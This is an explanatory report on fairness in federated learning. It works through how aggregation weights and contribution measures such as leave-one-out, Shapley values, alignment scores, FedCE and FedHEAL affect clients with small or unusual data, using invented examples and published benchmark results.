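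This protection depends on the standard weights. Suppose the server in the example with 20 samples raises $w$ from 0.77 to 0.79 as a reward. The errors become 1.63 and 0.47, so both clients still do better than they would alone. But the ratio between the errors is 3.45, while the ratio between their amounts of data is 3.33. A bonus for the larger contributor can therefore make the smaller one's error more than proportional without giving either client a reason to leave. In this example, that happens only when $w$ is between about 0.78 and 0.80.

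The result also assumes that clients know when they are losing out and can act on it. Even if a contract or a regulator keeps them in the federation, an error above the proportional level means that sharing has made at least one member worse off, as Donahue and Kleinberg point out. This should prompt the organiser to change the weights or the membership.

### What the model leaves out

The formulas give averages over all the clients that might have joined, but a particular small client loses more from a high $w$ the further its true value is from the large client's. For a known distance $d$, the expected gap is $d^2(2w-1)$. According to a theorem in *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (2026), federation gives a client a better performance guarantee than local training if the benefit of pooled data is greater than a heterogeneity penalty that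 depends on how much the client differs from the pooled population. The theorem covers a wider range of tasks but compares guarantees, so it can't give exact errors like those in the tables above.

Donahue and Kleinberg show that their formulas also hold for linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs, as long as each client has many more samples than the model has parameters. Neural networks are harder to describe with such formulas. The average of two estimates always lies between them, but the average of two networks may work for neither client, as may have happened in the X-ray federation.

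Some parts of a network also vary more between clients than others, a difference that a single $\sigma^2$ for the whole model would hide. In *PLayer-FL*, Elhussein, Pollet and Gürsov (2025) trained networks separately from the same starting point on clients' differing data and compared them layer by layer. The early layers, which pick out general features, stayed similar across clients, while the later ones diverged sharply. This pattern appeared after a single pass over the data.

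Some features of the simple model do carry over. Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, had clients measure how the accuracy of a shared network on their own held-out data changed with their aggregation weight. The curves were smooth with a single peak between 0 and 1, just as both clients in the example prefer a weight below 1. Yashwanth and colleagues also argue that one fixed set of weights often can't satisfy every client when their data differ greatly.

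In an image-recognition experiment, clients could reject any global model that did worse than their own local one. Under federated averaging, participation fell to between 0.8 and 11.3 per cent, depending on the dataset and how the clients' data differed. Clients rejected a poor first model, so the server had fewer updates to work with and the next model was even worse. On CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten categories, accuracy ended at 17 per cent.

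Much of this collapse came from the first few rounds, when the global model was still poor. Accuracy reached 48 per cent when Yashwanth and colleagues made every client take part for five rounds before allowing refusals. Choosing the weights to meet clients' reported requirements raised accuracy to 67 per cent, but the participation rate was still only 53 per cent.

Repeated rounds also complicate the comparison with training alone. In Donahue and Kleinberg's model, a client compares two finished estimates. In practice, it may have to accept a worse model for a long time before the shared one becomes useful. The weights also apply in every round, so their effects can build up. Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026), in *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, simulated clients that pay for each round of training and adjust how much data they contribute. After 200 rounds,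 between 79 and 100 per cent of them had still done worse in total than they would have with a fully trained standalone model. This comparison is deliberately strict because it ignores the cost of training the standalone model. Capping each client's contribution to keep its running loss small made contributions collapse in 56 of 57 runs.

Finally, the model assumes that every client's samples are equally noisy on average, so a client with more data is always a better source of information. In practice, a large dataset can be of low quality. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) warns that weighting by size can harm the shared model when the largest clients also have low-quality data. The formulas above can show this effect if we give each client its own noise level. Suppose the large client's 20 samples are four times as noisy as the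 small client's 6. Its standalone error is then 2.00, worse than the small client's 1.67. With weights by data size, the large client's error falls to 1.38, while the small client's rises to 2.46. The gap is still 1.08, as before, but the client with the less reliable estimate now gets the better result because the weights depend on the number of samples and ignore their quality.

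## How is contribution measured, and does the measure decide who falls behind?

The number of examples a client holds is one measure of its contribution, but other measures can rank the same clients in the opposite order. If the server turns contribution scores into aggregation weights, the choice of measure determines whose data the global model fits best.

### Five measures for the same three hospitals

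Suppose hospitals P and Q each have 1,000 images from the same kind of scanner, and hospital R has 500 images from another kind. The server tests every model on equal numbers of images from both kinds of scanner, in a task where guessing is right half the time. The accuracies below are invented for illustration.

| Hospitals training together | Accuracy on P and Q's kind of image (%) | Accuracy on R's kind (%) | Overall (%) | Gain over guessing |
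|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| P alone, or Q alone | 86 | 54 | 70 | 20 |
| R alone | 50 | 62 | 56 | 6 |
| P and Q | 92 | 56 | 74 | 24 |
| P and R, or Q and R | 86 | 78 | 82 | 32 |
| All three | 91 | 81 | 86 | 36 |

Data size is trivial to compute. P and Q each hold 40 per cent of the images and R holds 20 per cent. But the server usually has to rely on the counts that clients report, and Jiang and colleagues point out that a client can inflate its count by repeating images.

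Standalone accuracy takes one training run per client. It gives P and Q 70 per cent each and R 56 per cent.

Leave-one-out contribution is the loss in value when one client is absent:

$$LOO_k = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{k\})$$

Here $N$ is the full set of $K$ clients, and $v(S)$ is the value of the model that a group $S$ trains, measured as the model's gain over guessing. The calculation needs $K+1$ training runs. P and Q score 4 each, because removing either one alone lowers the value from 36 to 32, and R scores 12. P and Q score low because each can stand in for the other, but if both left, the value would fall to 6. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) criticises leave-one-out for overlooking such interactions between clients' data.

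The Shapley value takes them into account by averaging a client's marginal contribution over all the groups it could join:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the clients in $S$ come before client $k$ when all the clients join in random order. With three clients, it is simplest to list all six orders and record how much each hospital adds when it joins.

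| Order of joining | P adds | Q adds | R adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| P, R, Q | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Q, P, R | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Q, R, P | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| R, P, Q | 26 | 4 | 6 |
| R, Q, P | 4 | 26 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 13 | 13 | 10 |

The three Shapley values add up to 36, the full gain, whereas the leave-one-out scores add up to only 20. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) lists adding up to the full gain as one of the properties that make the Shapley value attractive for sharing out rewards. The Shapley value also gives zero to a client that adds nothing to any group, and the same score to two clients that add the same to every group.

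The drawback is that an exact calculation requires training a separate model for every possible group of clients, which takes 7 runs for three clients, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

Alignment is much cheaper. The server compares the direction of a client's update $\Delta_k$ with that of the combined update $\Delta$:

$$\cos(\Delta_k, \Delta) = \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

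Cosine gradient Shapley value (CGSV) approximates a client's Shapley value by the cosine similarity between the client's update and the server's combined update. The similarity is 1 if the two updates point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose clients P and Q send identical updates and client R sends one of equal length at right angles to theirs. If the server weights updates by data size, and P and Q together hold four times as much data as R, the similarity is 0.97 for P and Q and 0.24 for R.

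The next table shows the weights that would result if the server set them in proportion to each score. For standalone accuracy, the score used is the gain over guessing. The last column applies Donahue and Kleinberg's two-client formula, $2\sigma^2(2w-1)$, treating P and Q as one client with combined weight $w$ because their data are alike.

| Measure | Cost | P and Q, each | R | R's weight | How far R's error exceeds P and Q's |
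|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data size | none | 1,000 | 500 | 20% | $1.2\sigma^2$ |
| Standalone accuracy | $K$ training runs | 70% | 56% | 13% | $1.5\sigma^2$ |
| Leave-one-out | $K+1$ training runs | 4 | 12 | 60% | $-0.4\sigma^2$ |
| Shapley value | $2^K-1$ training runs | 13 | 10 | 28% | $0.9\sigma^2$ |
| Alignment | one comparison per client per round | 0.97 | 0.24 | 11% | $1.6\sigma^2$ |

R falls furthest behind with alignment and comes out slightly ahead with leave-one-out, although its data are the same throughout.

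### Cheaper estimates of the Shapley value

Most approximations avoid retraining. The server trains one model with everyone, keeps the updates from each round, and adds up different subsets of them to see what model each group would have produced in that round. It then averages or adds each client's scores over all rounds. This still means testing every subset, so many methods test only a random sample of joining orders. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (Kuznetsov and Wang, 2026) estimates that sampling takes roughly $K(\log K)^2$ evaluations for $K$ clients, instead of $2^K$. GTG-Shapley, which Pejo (2026) uses in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, reduces the number of evaluations further by skipping rounds in which the global model barely improves.

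These shortcuts measure something slightly different. Removing R's update from round 50 doesn't remove the effect of its updates in rounds 1 to 49, so the result isn't the model that P and Q would have trained without R.

The estimates also depend on how the server combines updates. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) calculated clients' shares of the total contribution under eight aggregation methods. In several of its CIFAR-10 tests, a client's share varied between methods with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 percentage points. A client could therefore gain or lose a sizeable part of its reward because of a technical choice unrelated to its data. The proposed remedy picks an aggregation method at random each round and averages the scores over many full training runs. This cut the variation to at most a quarter of its former size, but it requires much more training. The paper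 also reports that the averages are closer to the "ground truth", but it defines this as each client's share of the data, which would be wrong for a client like R.

Privacy protection can rule out most of these methods. Many federations use secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Only the client can then subtract its own update from the total and calculate its leave-one-out score, and Jaramillo Velez and colleagues warn that a selfish client could report a false one. They propose two alternative scores. Fair-Private averages what a client adds on its own with what the group loses without it, then rescales the results to add up to the total. In the example it gives P and Q 13.1 each and R 9.8, very close to the Shapley values, but clients still score themselves. Everybody-Else estimates each client's score from the other clients' measurements, so no client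 can directly raise its own. It gives 12.2, 12.2 and 11.5, which narrows the difference between the hospitals. In tests on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues found that both scores came closer to the Shapley ranking than leave-one-out did.

### When rare data look worthless

R's alignment score is low because the other two hospitals have a different scanner and more images, which makes R's update differ from the combined one. The low score doesn't mean that R's images are poor, since alignment partly measures data size. Jiang and colleagues saw this in a group of six prostate-scan clients, where the client with the most images dominated the combined update, so its own update was very similar to it. If the server uses alignment to set weights, the effect grows from round to round, because a client with more weight pulls the combined update closer to its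 own.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues object that alignment ignores the size of an update and which features it changes, so two models can look similar but behave very differently. The combined update may also contain bad contributions, which makes it an unreliable standard.

Standalone accuracy undervalues R for a different reason. R trained on few images, none from the other scanner, so it does badly on a shared test set. CFFL, the method proposed in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, relies on this kind of validation accuracy. Huang and colleagues warn that methods that score clients individually may give low reputations to clients with very different data. Ashraf, Peerzada and colleagues (2025), in *ATR-Bench*, add that clients with small datasets can suffer too.

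Leave-one-out and the Shapley value can recognise R's contribution, but only if the test set contains enough images like R's. The example used equal numbers of both kinds. Changing the mix, without changing any model, gives these leave-one-out scores:

| R's kind of image in the test set | P's score | R's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 0% | 5.0 | −1.0 |

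R would score slightly below P on a test set that mirrors the pooled data, because R holds 20 per cent of the images. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume a test set that represents the overall population, which is reasonable if the aim is a model that works well on average. But a population-weighted test set builds the majority's advantage into the contribution scores before the server has set any weights.

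There is also a case for R's low score, because R's data improves accuracy only on its own kind of image. When R joins P and Q, accuracy on R's kind rises from 56 to 81 per cent, while accuracy on theirs falls from 92 to 91. P and Q could fairly object to rewarding R for a model that helps only R's patients. Whether that objection holds depends on the federation's purpose. If P and Q expect to buy R's kind of scanner, or the group plans to offer its model to other hospitals, R's images are valuable to everyone.

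### How FedCE scores difference

FedCE, the method of Jiang and colleagues, turns the logic of alignment round. It gives a client a higher score the more its update differs from everyone else's, and the worse the other clients' model does on its data. Every round, each client calculates two quantities:

$$\Gamma^{cos}_k = 1 - \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_{-k}), \qquad \Gamma^{err}_k = \text{error of } w_{-k} \text{ on client } k\text{'s validation data}$$

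Here $\Delta_{-k}$ is the combined update of the other clients. The model $w_{-k}$ is the global model with client $k$'s part subtracted, which avoids training an extra model. FedCE rescales each quantity to sum to 1 across clients, then either multiplies or adds the two. A client's aggregation weight is its share of the scores accumulated over all rounds so far.

In the three-hospital example, $\Gamma^{cos}$ is 0.11 for P and Q and 1 for R, or 9, 9 and 83 per cent after rescaling. Suppose the model without R makes three times as many errors on R's images as the model without P makes on P's, and the result for Q is the same as for P. The error shares are then 20, 20 and 60 per cent. Adding the two sets of shares and rescaling gives R 71 per cent of the weight, while multiplying them and rescaling gives it 93 per cent. Multiplication favours an outlier much more, but in this small group either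 method gives R more weight than the other two hospitals combined.

Jiang and colleagues present the result as an estimate of contribution, inspired by the Shapley value. But the error term measures need at least as much as contribution. It shows how badly a client would fare if the others left it out, whether or not they gain anything from its data. FedCE can seem to reconcile the two kinds of fairness because it gives a client a high contribution score for roughly the same reason that cross-client fairness would give that client more weight.

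*Fair Federated Learning under Domain Skew with Local Consistency and Domain Diversity* (2024) objects that FedCE needs an additional validation set, which clients with little data can hardly spare. Jiang and colleagues say that it needs no extra validation data, because each client uses part of its own. In their experiment, every client set aside a quarter of its images for validation. The clients also calculate their own scores, so a client could gain weight by exaggerating its error.

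### FedCE on retinal and prostate images

Jiang and colleagues tested FedCE on the retinal photographs, where the task was to outline the optic disc and the cup at its centre, and on MRI scans of the prostate. Each collection came from six sources that acted as clients. They ran each experiment three times, training for 200 rounds with one pass over the local data per round. They tested every client on its own images and used the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of their areas. The Dice scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

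Client 5 was a clear outlier in the retinal data. Jiang and colleagues describe the format of its photographs as "dual" and that of all the others as "mono". Client 5 had 80 of the 905 training images, while client 6 had 400. To find each client's actual contribution, the researchers trained six more models, leaving out a different client each time.

| Retinal client | Training images | Share of images (%) | Share of leave-one-out contribution (%) |
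|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5.5 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 98 | 10.8 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 47 | 5.2 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 230 | 25.4 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 80 | 8.8 | 44.0 |
| 6 | 400 | 44.2 | 5.5 |

Data size was badly misleading here. The client with the most images made the least difference, probably because other clients had similar ones.

Jiang and colleagues compared FedCE with federated averaging and four other methods. CFFL and CGSV were designed to give better models to higher contributors. FedCI sets aggregation weights using an existing contribution index, which is based on the validation accuracy of intermediate models. The last, q-FedAvg, from *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, gives more weight to clients with higher error. In the table, "match" is the correlation between a method's aggregation weights and the leave-one-out contributions.

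| Retinal images | Client 5 | Average of the other five | Standard deviation, all six | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 79.77 | 87.9 | 3.95 | – |
| Federated averaging | 40.81 | 85.8 | 18.66 | −0.40 |
| q-FedAvg | 44.68 | 88.1 | 17.80 | 0.63 |
| CFFL | 41.12 | 87.6 | 19.02 | 0.01 |
| FedCI | 40.99 | 88.0 | 19.24 | −0.12 |
| CGSV | 33.79 | 86.8 | 21.80 | −0.45 |
| FedCE, multiplied | 57.30 | 88.2 | 12.70 | 0.95 |
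| FedCE, added | 54.42 | 88.6 | 14.03 | 0.96 |

CGSV, which scores clients by alignment, gave client 5 its lowest score and had the largest spread. It also tended to give higher weights to clients with lower leave-one-out contributions. This is consistent with the three-hospital example, although the way CGSV distributes models may also have lowered client 5's score. Under CFFL and FedCI, client 5 scored about the same as under federated averaging, and the spread was larger only because the other clients improved.

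The multiplied version of FedCE raised client 5's score by 16.5 points over federated averaging, and the average of the other five rose from 85.8 to 88.2. Only client 6, the largest, scored lower, falling from 90.79 to 90.25. Client 5's score varied by 6.6 points across the three runs of federated averaging and by 1.3 under multiplied FedCE, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. The seven-point difference between CGSV and federated averaging is less certain.

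Even so, every joint method left client 5 more than 22 points below its standalone model. With multiplied FedCE, only three of the six clients beat their standalone models, none by more than two points. A better weight reduced client 5's loss, but one shared model still couldn't perform well on both formats.

The prostate scans were more alike, and the differences between methods were much smaller.

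| Prostate scans | Client 5 | Average of the other five | Standard deviation, all six | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 86.70 | 88.0 | 2.26 | – |
| Federated averaging | 83.87 | 88.6 | 2.90 | 0.03 |
| q-FedAvg | 84.27 | 88.7 | 2.52 | 0.63 |
| CFFL | 82.11 | 88.6 | 3.20 | 0.75 |
| FedCI | 83.96 | 88.6 | 2.68 | 0.00 |
| CGSV | 83.47 | 88.5 | 2.91 | −0.02 |
| FedCE, multiplied | 85.68 | 88.8 | 2.22 | 0.93 |
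| FedCE, added | 84.99 | 88.9 | 2.43 | 0.94 |

Client 5 again did worse under every joint method than alone, although this time it contributed more than most clients by either measure. It had the second-largest dataset, with 389 of 2,342 images, and by far the largest leave-one-out contribution, at 68 per cent. CFFL's weights matched the contributions fairly well, but client 5 had its lowest score under that method, so a good match does not necessarily help the outlier.

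The match scores of 0.93 to 0.96 are correlations that depend almost entirely on whether client 5 gets the most weight, because there are only six clients and client 5 contributes far more than the others. A rule that gave client 5 extra weight and treated the other five equally would score 0.97 on the retinal data and 0.96 on the prostate data. FedCE identified the top contributor in both cases, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether it can rank the other five.

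Jiang and colleagues also found that basing the score on the direction of the update alone or the error alone lowered performance on both tasks, though only slightly on the prostate data. When they removed client 5 from the retinal group, the relative weights of the other clients changed by less than one percentage point.

### Telling rare data from bad data

A client with mislabelled images can also send an unusual update, and the other clients' model will make predictions that don't match its labels. FedCE's two quantities may therefore give bad data a high score. Jiang and colleagues used a separate calculation that identified free riders, which repeated one image many times, within ten rounds on the retinal data. They left malicious clients and noisy data for future work.

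Kuznetsov and Wang approach the problem from the other side, with a small set of trusted data on the server. In each round, the server trains briefly on these validation data and uses the resulting update, $\Delta_{val}$, as a reference. It values any group of clients by how close their average update $\Delta_S$ comes to this reference:

$$v(S) = \left(1 + \frac{\lVert \Delta_S - \Delta_{val} \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_{val} \rVert^2}\right)^{-1}$$

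A perfect match has a value of 1, and a group with no clients has a value of 0.5. The server estimates each client's Shapley value from $v$ and adds it to the client's running total, which Kuznetsov and Wang call the trajectory Shapley value. Their method, FedTSV, sets the aggregation weights in proportion to these totals and gives clients with a negative total a weight of zero.

FedTSV was tested on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients over 500 rounds, with ten clients taking part in each round. In one version, 50 clients had similar data, 30 had very different mixes of categories, and 20 were malicious clients that changed their labels. FedTSV had the highest final accuracy of the four methods tested. It gave zero weight to every malicious client, but also to many of the honest clients with unusual data. CGSV did worse at telling the groups apart. It gave many honest clients almost no weight and gave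 the largest weight to a malicious client. Leave-one-out kept the malicious clients' weights small and gave appreciable weights to most honest clients, including the unusual ones, but its global accuracy was lower than FedTSV's.

Kuznetsov and Wang report accuracy only for the global model on a common test set, so how much accuracy the unusual clients lose is unknown. They interpret a zero weight as a sign that the update added little that was useful for the validation data. The three-hospital example shows how much the weight depends on that data. The example assumes that the reference update mixes the two scanners' directions in the same proportions as the validation images. R then gets 75 per cent of the weight in a single round if half the images are R's kind, but none if 20 per cent are, which is R's true share of the data. The calculation is idealised, but it suggests that an honest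 minority client can be excluded even when the validation set is representative.

### Which quality the score counts

These measures usually define a model's value by its accuracy or error. Pejo tested whether the same clients would also score well on other qualities. One was reliability, meaning that the model's answers stay the same when random noise disturbs the input. Another was resilience to inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. Pejo also measured demographic parity, which requires the model to give a particular answer equally often for different groups of people. This is a form of group fairness, not cross-client fairness.

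The experiments covered images, film reviews and census records, with 4 or 20 clients whose data were either similar or different. Pejo scored every client by GTG-Shapley and by leave-one-out. No client scored highest on every quality tested, and some clients that improved accuracy made the model worse in other ways.

Pejo concludes that the scores are largely independent of one another, which holds better for groups of 20 clients than for groups of four. Of the 32 rank correlations between the accuracy score and another score, 21 were between −0.1 and 0.1, and the 11 stronger ones all came from groups of four. On CIFAR-10, when clients' data differed, accuracy had a correlation of −0.32 with reliability and −0.39 with resilience, so the clients that helped accuracy tended to weaken the model against noise and attack. On film reviews, these correlations were 0.31 and 0.24. Reliability and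 resilience were also correlated with each other, at above 0.5.

Noise may explain part of the apparent independence, because two noisy scores can look unrelated even if the underlying contributions are linked. Each client's effect is small in a group of 20, the scores varied a lot between repetitions, and GTG-Shapley and leave-one-out sometimes gave conflicting scores for the same quality. Even so, a federation that pays clients for accuracy alone can underpay one that makes the model more robust. Pejo didn't score clients on how evenly the model works across the federation, but a federation could define $v(S)$ that way.

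### Benchmarks that report both kinds of fairness

Few studies measure both contribution fairness and cross-client fairness for the same methods. *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (2025) tests on one global test set, as is usual in research on contribution fairness, but this can't show how well a model works for each client. *FL-MedSegBench* (2026), a benchmark for outlining structures in medical images, reports the average, spread and minimum of the clients' scores but doesn't measure contribution.

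The benchmark by Huang and colleagues reports both. It scores how well aggregation weights match leave-one-out contributions, with 1 as a perfect match. To measure a client's contribution, it subtracts the client's part from the global model, whereas Jiang and colleagues retrain without the client. The table shows results for two image collections, each with four very different sources. Digits contains handwritten, photographed and computer-generated numerals, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The standard deviations were calculated for this report from the accuracies on each source, because the benchmark's own figures for spread behave like variances.

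| Method | Digits: average accuracy (%) | Digits: match | Digits: standard deviation | PACS: average accuracy (%) | PACS: match | PACS: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 58.1 | 0.02 | 20.7 | 78.3 | 0.28 | 9.4 |
| FedDyn | 58.7 | 0.16 | 19.8 | 78.7 | 0.13 | 9.3 |
| FedProto | 68.2 | 0.56 | 23.4 | 83.5 | 0.54 | 6.3 |
| AFL | 76.9 | 0.64 | 25.6 | 82.2 | 0.90 | 5.6 |
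| FedNTD | 56.4 | 0.80 | 28.1 | 39.2 | 0.64 | 31.5 |

AFL is designed to protect the worst-served clients. The other methods mainly try to make training work better when clients' data differ.

On Digits, methods with a better match tended to have a larger spread between sources. The rank correlation between match and spread was 0.86 across the seven methods with both scores, including two that the table leaves out. On PACS it was −0.14, and AFL had both the best match and the smallest spread. These results don't support a general rule that improving one kind of fairness must worsen the other. They are also weak evidence for any rule, because they cover only seven methods and use a single fixed random seed.

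A high match can occur even when the model is useless. On a third collection, Office-Caltech, FedNTD had the best match of all, at 0.91, but its average accuracy on this ten-category task was 12 per cent. Huang and colleagues also average the leave-one-out loss over every client's test data, including the removed client's, so a client can score highly for improving results only on its own data.

The benchmark's results leave out CFFL, CGSV and FedCE, the methods built to reward contribution. Ashraf and colleagues published a benchmark with the same fairness metrics two years later, but its figures for the methods that Huang and colleagues tested match theirs exactly, so it isn't a second test. For the contribution-based methods, the six-client experiments by Jiang and colleagues remain the more direct comparison.

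## What happens when one weight is applied to a client's whole update?

A client's update contains a change to each of a neural network's thousands or millions of parameters. Under federated averaging, the server multiplies all these changes by the same aggregation weight. Many methods that reward contribution keep this single weight and change only how it is calculated. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) turns estimated Shapley values into weights for the clients' complete models, and *FeDABoost* (2025) gives more weight to clients with lower error. *FedRAW* (2026) uses a single weight per client for the opposite purpose, to protect clients whose data carry labels that few others have.

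In Donahue and Kleinberg's setting, clients shared a single estimate, so a weight had to apply to the whole update. In a neural network, a weight can apply to only part of the update, which matters because a client may need large changes to a few parameters and have little use for the rest.

### Four parameters, two clients

In an invented example, client A has an aggregation weight of 0.8 and client B has 0.2. The model has four parameters. Both clients need a change to parameter 1, only A needs one to parameter 2, only B needs one to parameter 3, and neither needs one to parameter 4. Each client's training changes all four anyway, so each update includes changes that client doesn't need.

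| Parameter | Who needs the change | A's change | B's change | Combined, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Combined, equal weights | Combined, unneeded changes dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | A | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 3 | B | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Neither | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The unequal weights move parameter 3 away from the value that suits B. They shrink the change that B needs from 1.0 to 0.2, but they shrink A's change, which does nothing for A, only from −0.5 to −0.4. Together, the weighted changes move the parameter by −0.2. Its distance from the value that suits B grows from 1.0 to 1.2, which increases B's divergence.

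A larger weight for B would help, but parameter 3 moves in the right direction only if that weight exceeds one third. The larger weight also strengthens B's unneeded change to parameter 2. With equal weights, A gets only 25% of the change it needs in parameter 2, down from 70%.

In the last column, the server drops the changes that a client doesn't need, then divides the weight for each parameter among the clients whose changes remain. Both clients get everything they need, even though A still has four times B's weight. This is an ideal case, because a real server can only estimate which changes matter. The method also fails if clients need conflicting changes to the same parameter. If A needed parameter 3 to fall by 0.5, the server would keep both changes and the result would be −0.2 again. Only separate models could then give each client what it needs.

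### Weights that reinforce themselves

The effect of a weight can also build up over many rounds if the weight depends on alignment, the similarity in direction between a client's update and the combined one. *FedAWA* (2025) gives higher weights to clients whose updates align with the combined update. *Similarity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Environments* (2026) favours clients whose models resemble their peers' models, to suppress noisy updates.

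In a simple example, three clients train a model with two parameters. Two send the update (1, 0) in every round, and the third sends (0, 1). All start with a weight of one third. After each round, the server sets each client's new weight in proportion to the cosine similarity between its update and the last combined update.

| Round | Third client's weight | Combined update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | (2/3, 1/3) |
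| 2 | 1/5 | (4/5, 1/5) |
| 3 | 1/9 | (8/9, 1/9) |
| 4 | 1/17 | (16/17, 1/17) |

In round 1, the first two clients have a similarity of 0.89 with the combined update and the third has 0.45. The scores are in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1, which gives the third client one fifth of the weight. If its weight in round $t$ is $x_t$, the next one is

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t}{2 - x_t}.$$

By round 11 it is 1/2049. If we treat the two similar clients as one, Donahue and Kleinberg's formula gives a gap of $0.67\sigma^2$ in round 1 and $1.76\sigma^2$ in round 4, close to its maximum of $2\sigma^2$.

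The decline depends on how many clients are on each side, not on the quality of the third client's data. The ratio of the majority's combined weight to the third client's doubles every round because the majority has two clients. With ten clients in the majority, it would grow tenfold each round. With one client on each side, the weights would never change.

A measure that gives more weight to clients that differ has the reverse effect. *CO-PFL* (2025) scores a client partly by the angle between its update and the average update of the others, much as FedCE does. If the score is one minus the cosine similarity, the third client gets 1 and each of the others gets 0.29, so the third client's weight is 0.63. The weight stays at 0.63 if the server compares each client with the plain average of the others. If the server uses the current weights in that average, the other two clients become the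 ones that differ once the third dominates the combined update, so the third client's weight oscillates before settling just under one half.

The third client would get the same 0.63 if its update pointed elsewhere because of mislabelled data. In *FedPCA*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) warn that existing methods for cross-client fairness are vulnerable to mislabelled data, and that methods designed to resist bad data tend to hinder fairness. FeDABoost partly guards against bad data by leaving out clients that do no better than random guessing and clipping extreme weights. FedRAW scores clients by the labels in their data, without using the direction of their updates.

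### Why real training may damp the effect

The example above assumes that the three clients send the same updates every round. Real clients start each round from the new global model, so a client that the model fits poorly has more to correct and is likely to send a larger update, while clients that it fits well send smaller ones. In the example, the third client's weight would stop falling if its update became twice as long as the others', and it would recover if the update grew longer still. This can't happen if the server scales all updates to the same length before combining them.

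The formula for the weights matters too. *CoRe-Fed* passes each client's alignment through an S-shaped function, so even a client at right angles to the rest keeps a sizeable weight. With the steeper of the paper's two settings for this function, the third client's weight in the toy case would stop at about 0.28. *CoRe-Fed* also gives more weight to clients that have taken part less often. It measures alignment by comparing the average of the features that each client's model extracts with an unweighted average over the clients, so the weights don't feed straight back into the scores.

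*FedeCouple* (2025) bases clients' weights on how well their local models perform, and these weights hardly changed over 100 rounds. The typical change from one round to the next was on the order of 0.00001, which would add up to about 0.001 even if every change went in the same direction. The clients' data stayed the same, so their relative performance did too. This result is reassuring about performance-based weights but is little evidence about alignment-based weights, because *FedeCouple* doesn't measure clients against the combined update.

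*Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) reports only modest gains from contribution-based weights. One suggested reason is that all clients keep training on the same global model, so the benefit of better weights tapers off.

Some designs, such as the Owen sampling method, use contribution scores both to weight clients and to choose which ones take part in the next round. The Owen sampling method usually picks high scorers and occasionally tries others, so a client with a low score may have few chances to improve it. The scores have a fairly small effect on the weights, since a difference of 0.1 between two clients' scores makes one weight only about 11 per cent larger than the other.

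### Dropping the changes that matter less

*Fair Federated Learning under Domain Skew with Local Consistency and Domain Diversity* proposes FedHEAL, a method that tries to find the changes each client needs. It is based on the observation that clients keep pushing some parameters in the same direction round after round. In an experiment with four clients, almost half the parameters in one randomly chosen layer moved in the same direction in more than 90 of 100 rounds. If a client has to keep making the same correction, the global model probably doesn't fit it.

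The server therefore records how often each client has raised or lowered each parameter. The consistency $c_{k,i}$ of client $k$'s latest change to parameter $i$ is the share of rounds in which the client moved that parameter in the same direction. FedHEAL drops the change if its consistency is below a threshold $\tau$, and divides the weight among the clients whose changes remain:

$$q_{k,i} = \frac{\mathbb{1}[c_{k,i} \ge \tau]\; p_k}{\sum_j \mathbb{1}[c_{j,i} \ge \tau]\; p_j}$$

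Here $p_k$ is the client's ordinary aggregation weight, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If B is the only client whose change to parameter 3 passes, B gets all the weight for that parameter, as in the last column of the four-parameter table.

The best thresholds were 0.3 and 0.4, lower than the description of the method suggests. A parameter that a client moves up and down at random has a consistency of about 0.5, so it passes. These thresholds mostly remove changes that go against the client's usual direction. The rule also doesn't distinguish a real need from a persistent mistake, since a client with the same wrong labels in every round will probably move parameters in a consistent direction too.

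The second part of FedHEAL changes the client weights $p_k$, but still uses a single number for each client. It gives more weight to clients with larger updates, on the theory that a large update means the global model fits that client's data poorly.

Adding FedHEAL to federated averaging and to each of six other training methods raised average accuracy and narrowed the spread in accuracy between data sources on both image collections tested. According to the paper, the method is sensitive to its settings and can become unstable if they are badly chosen.

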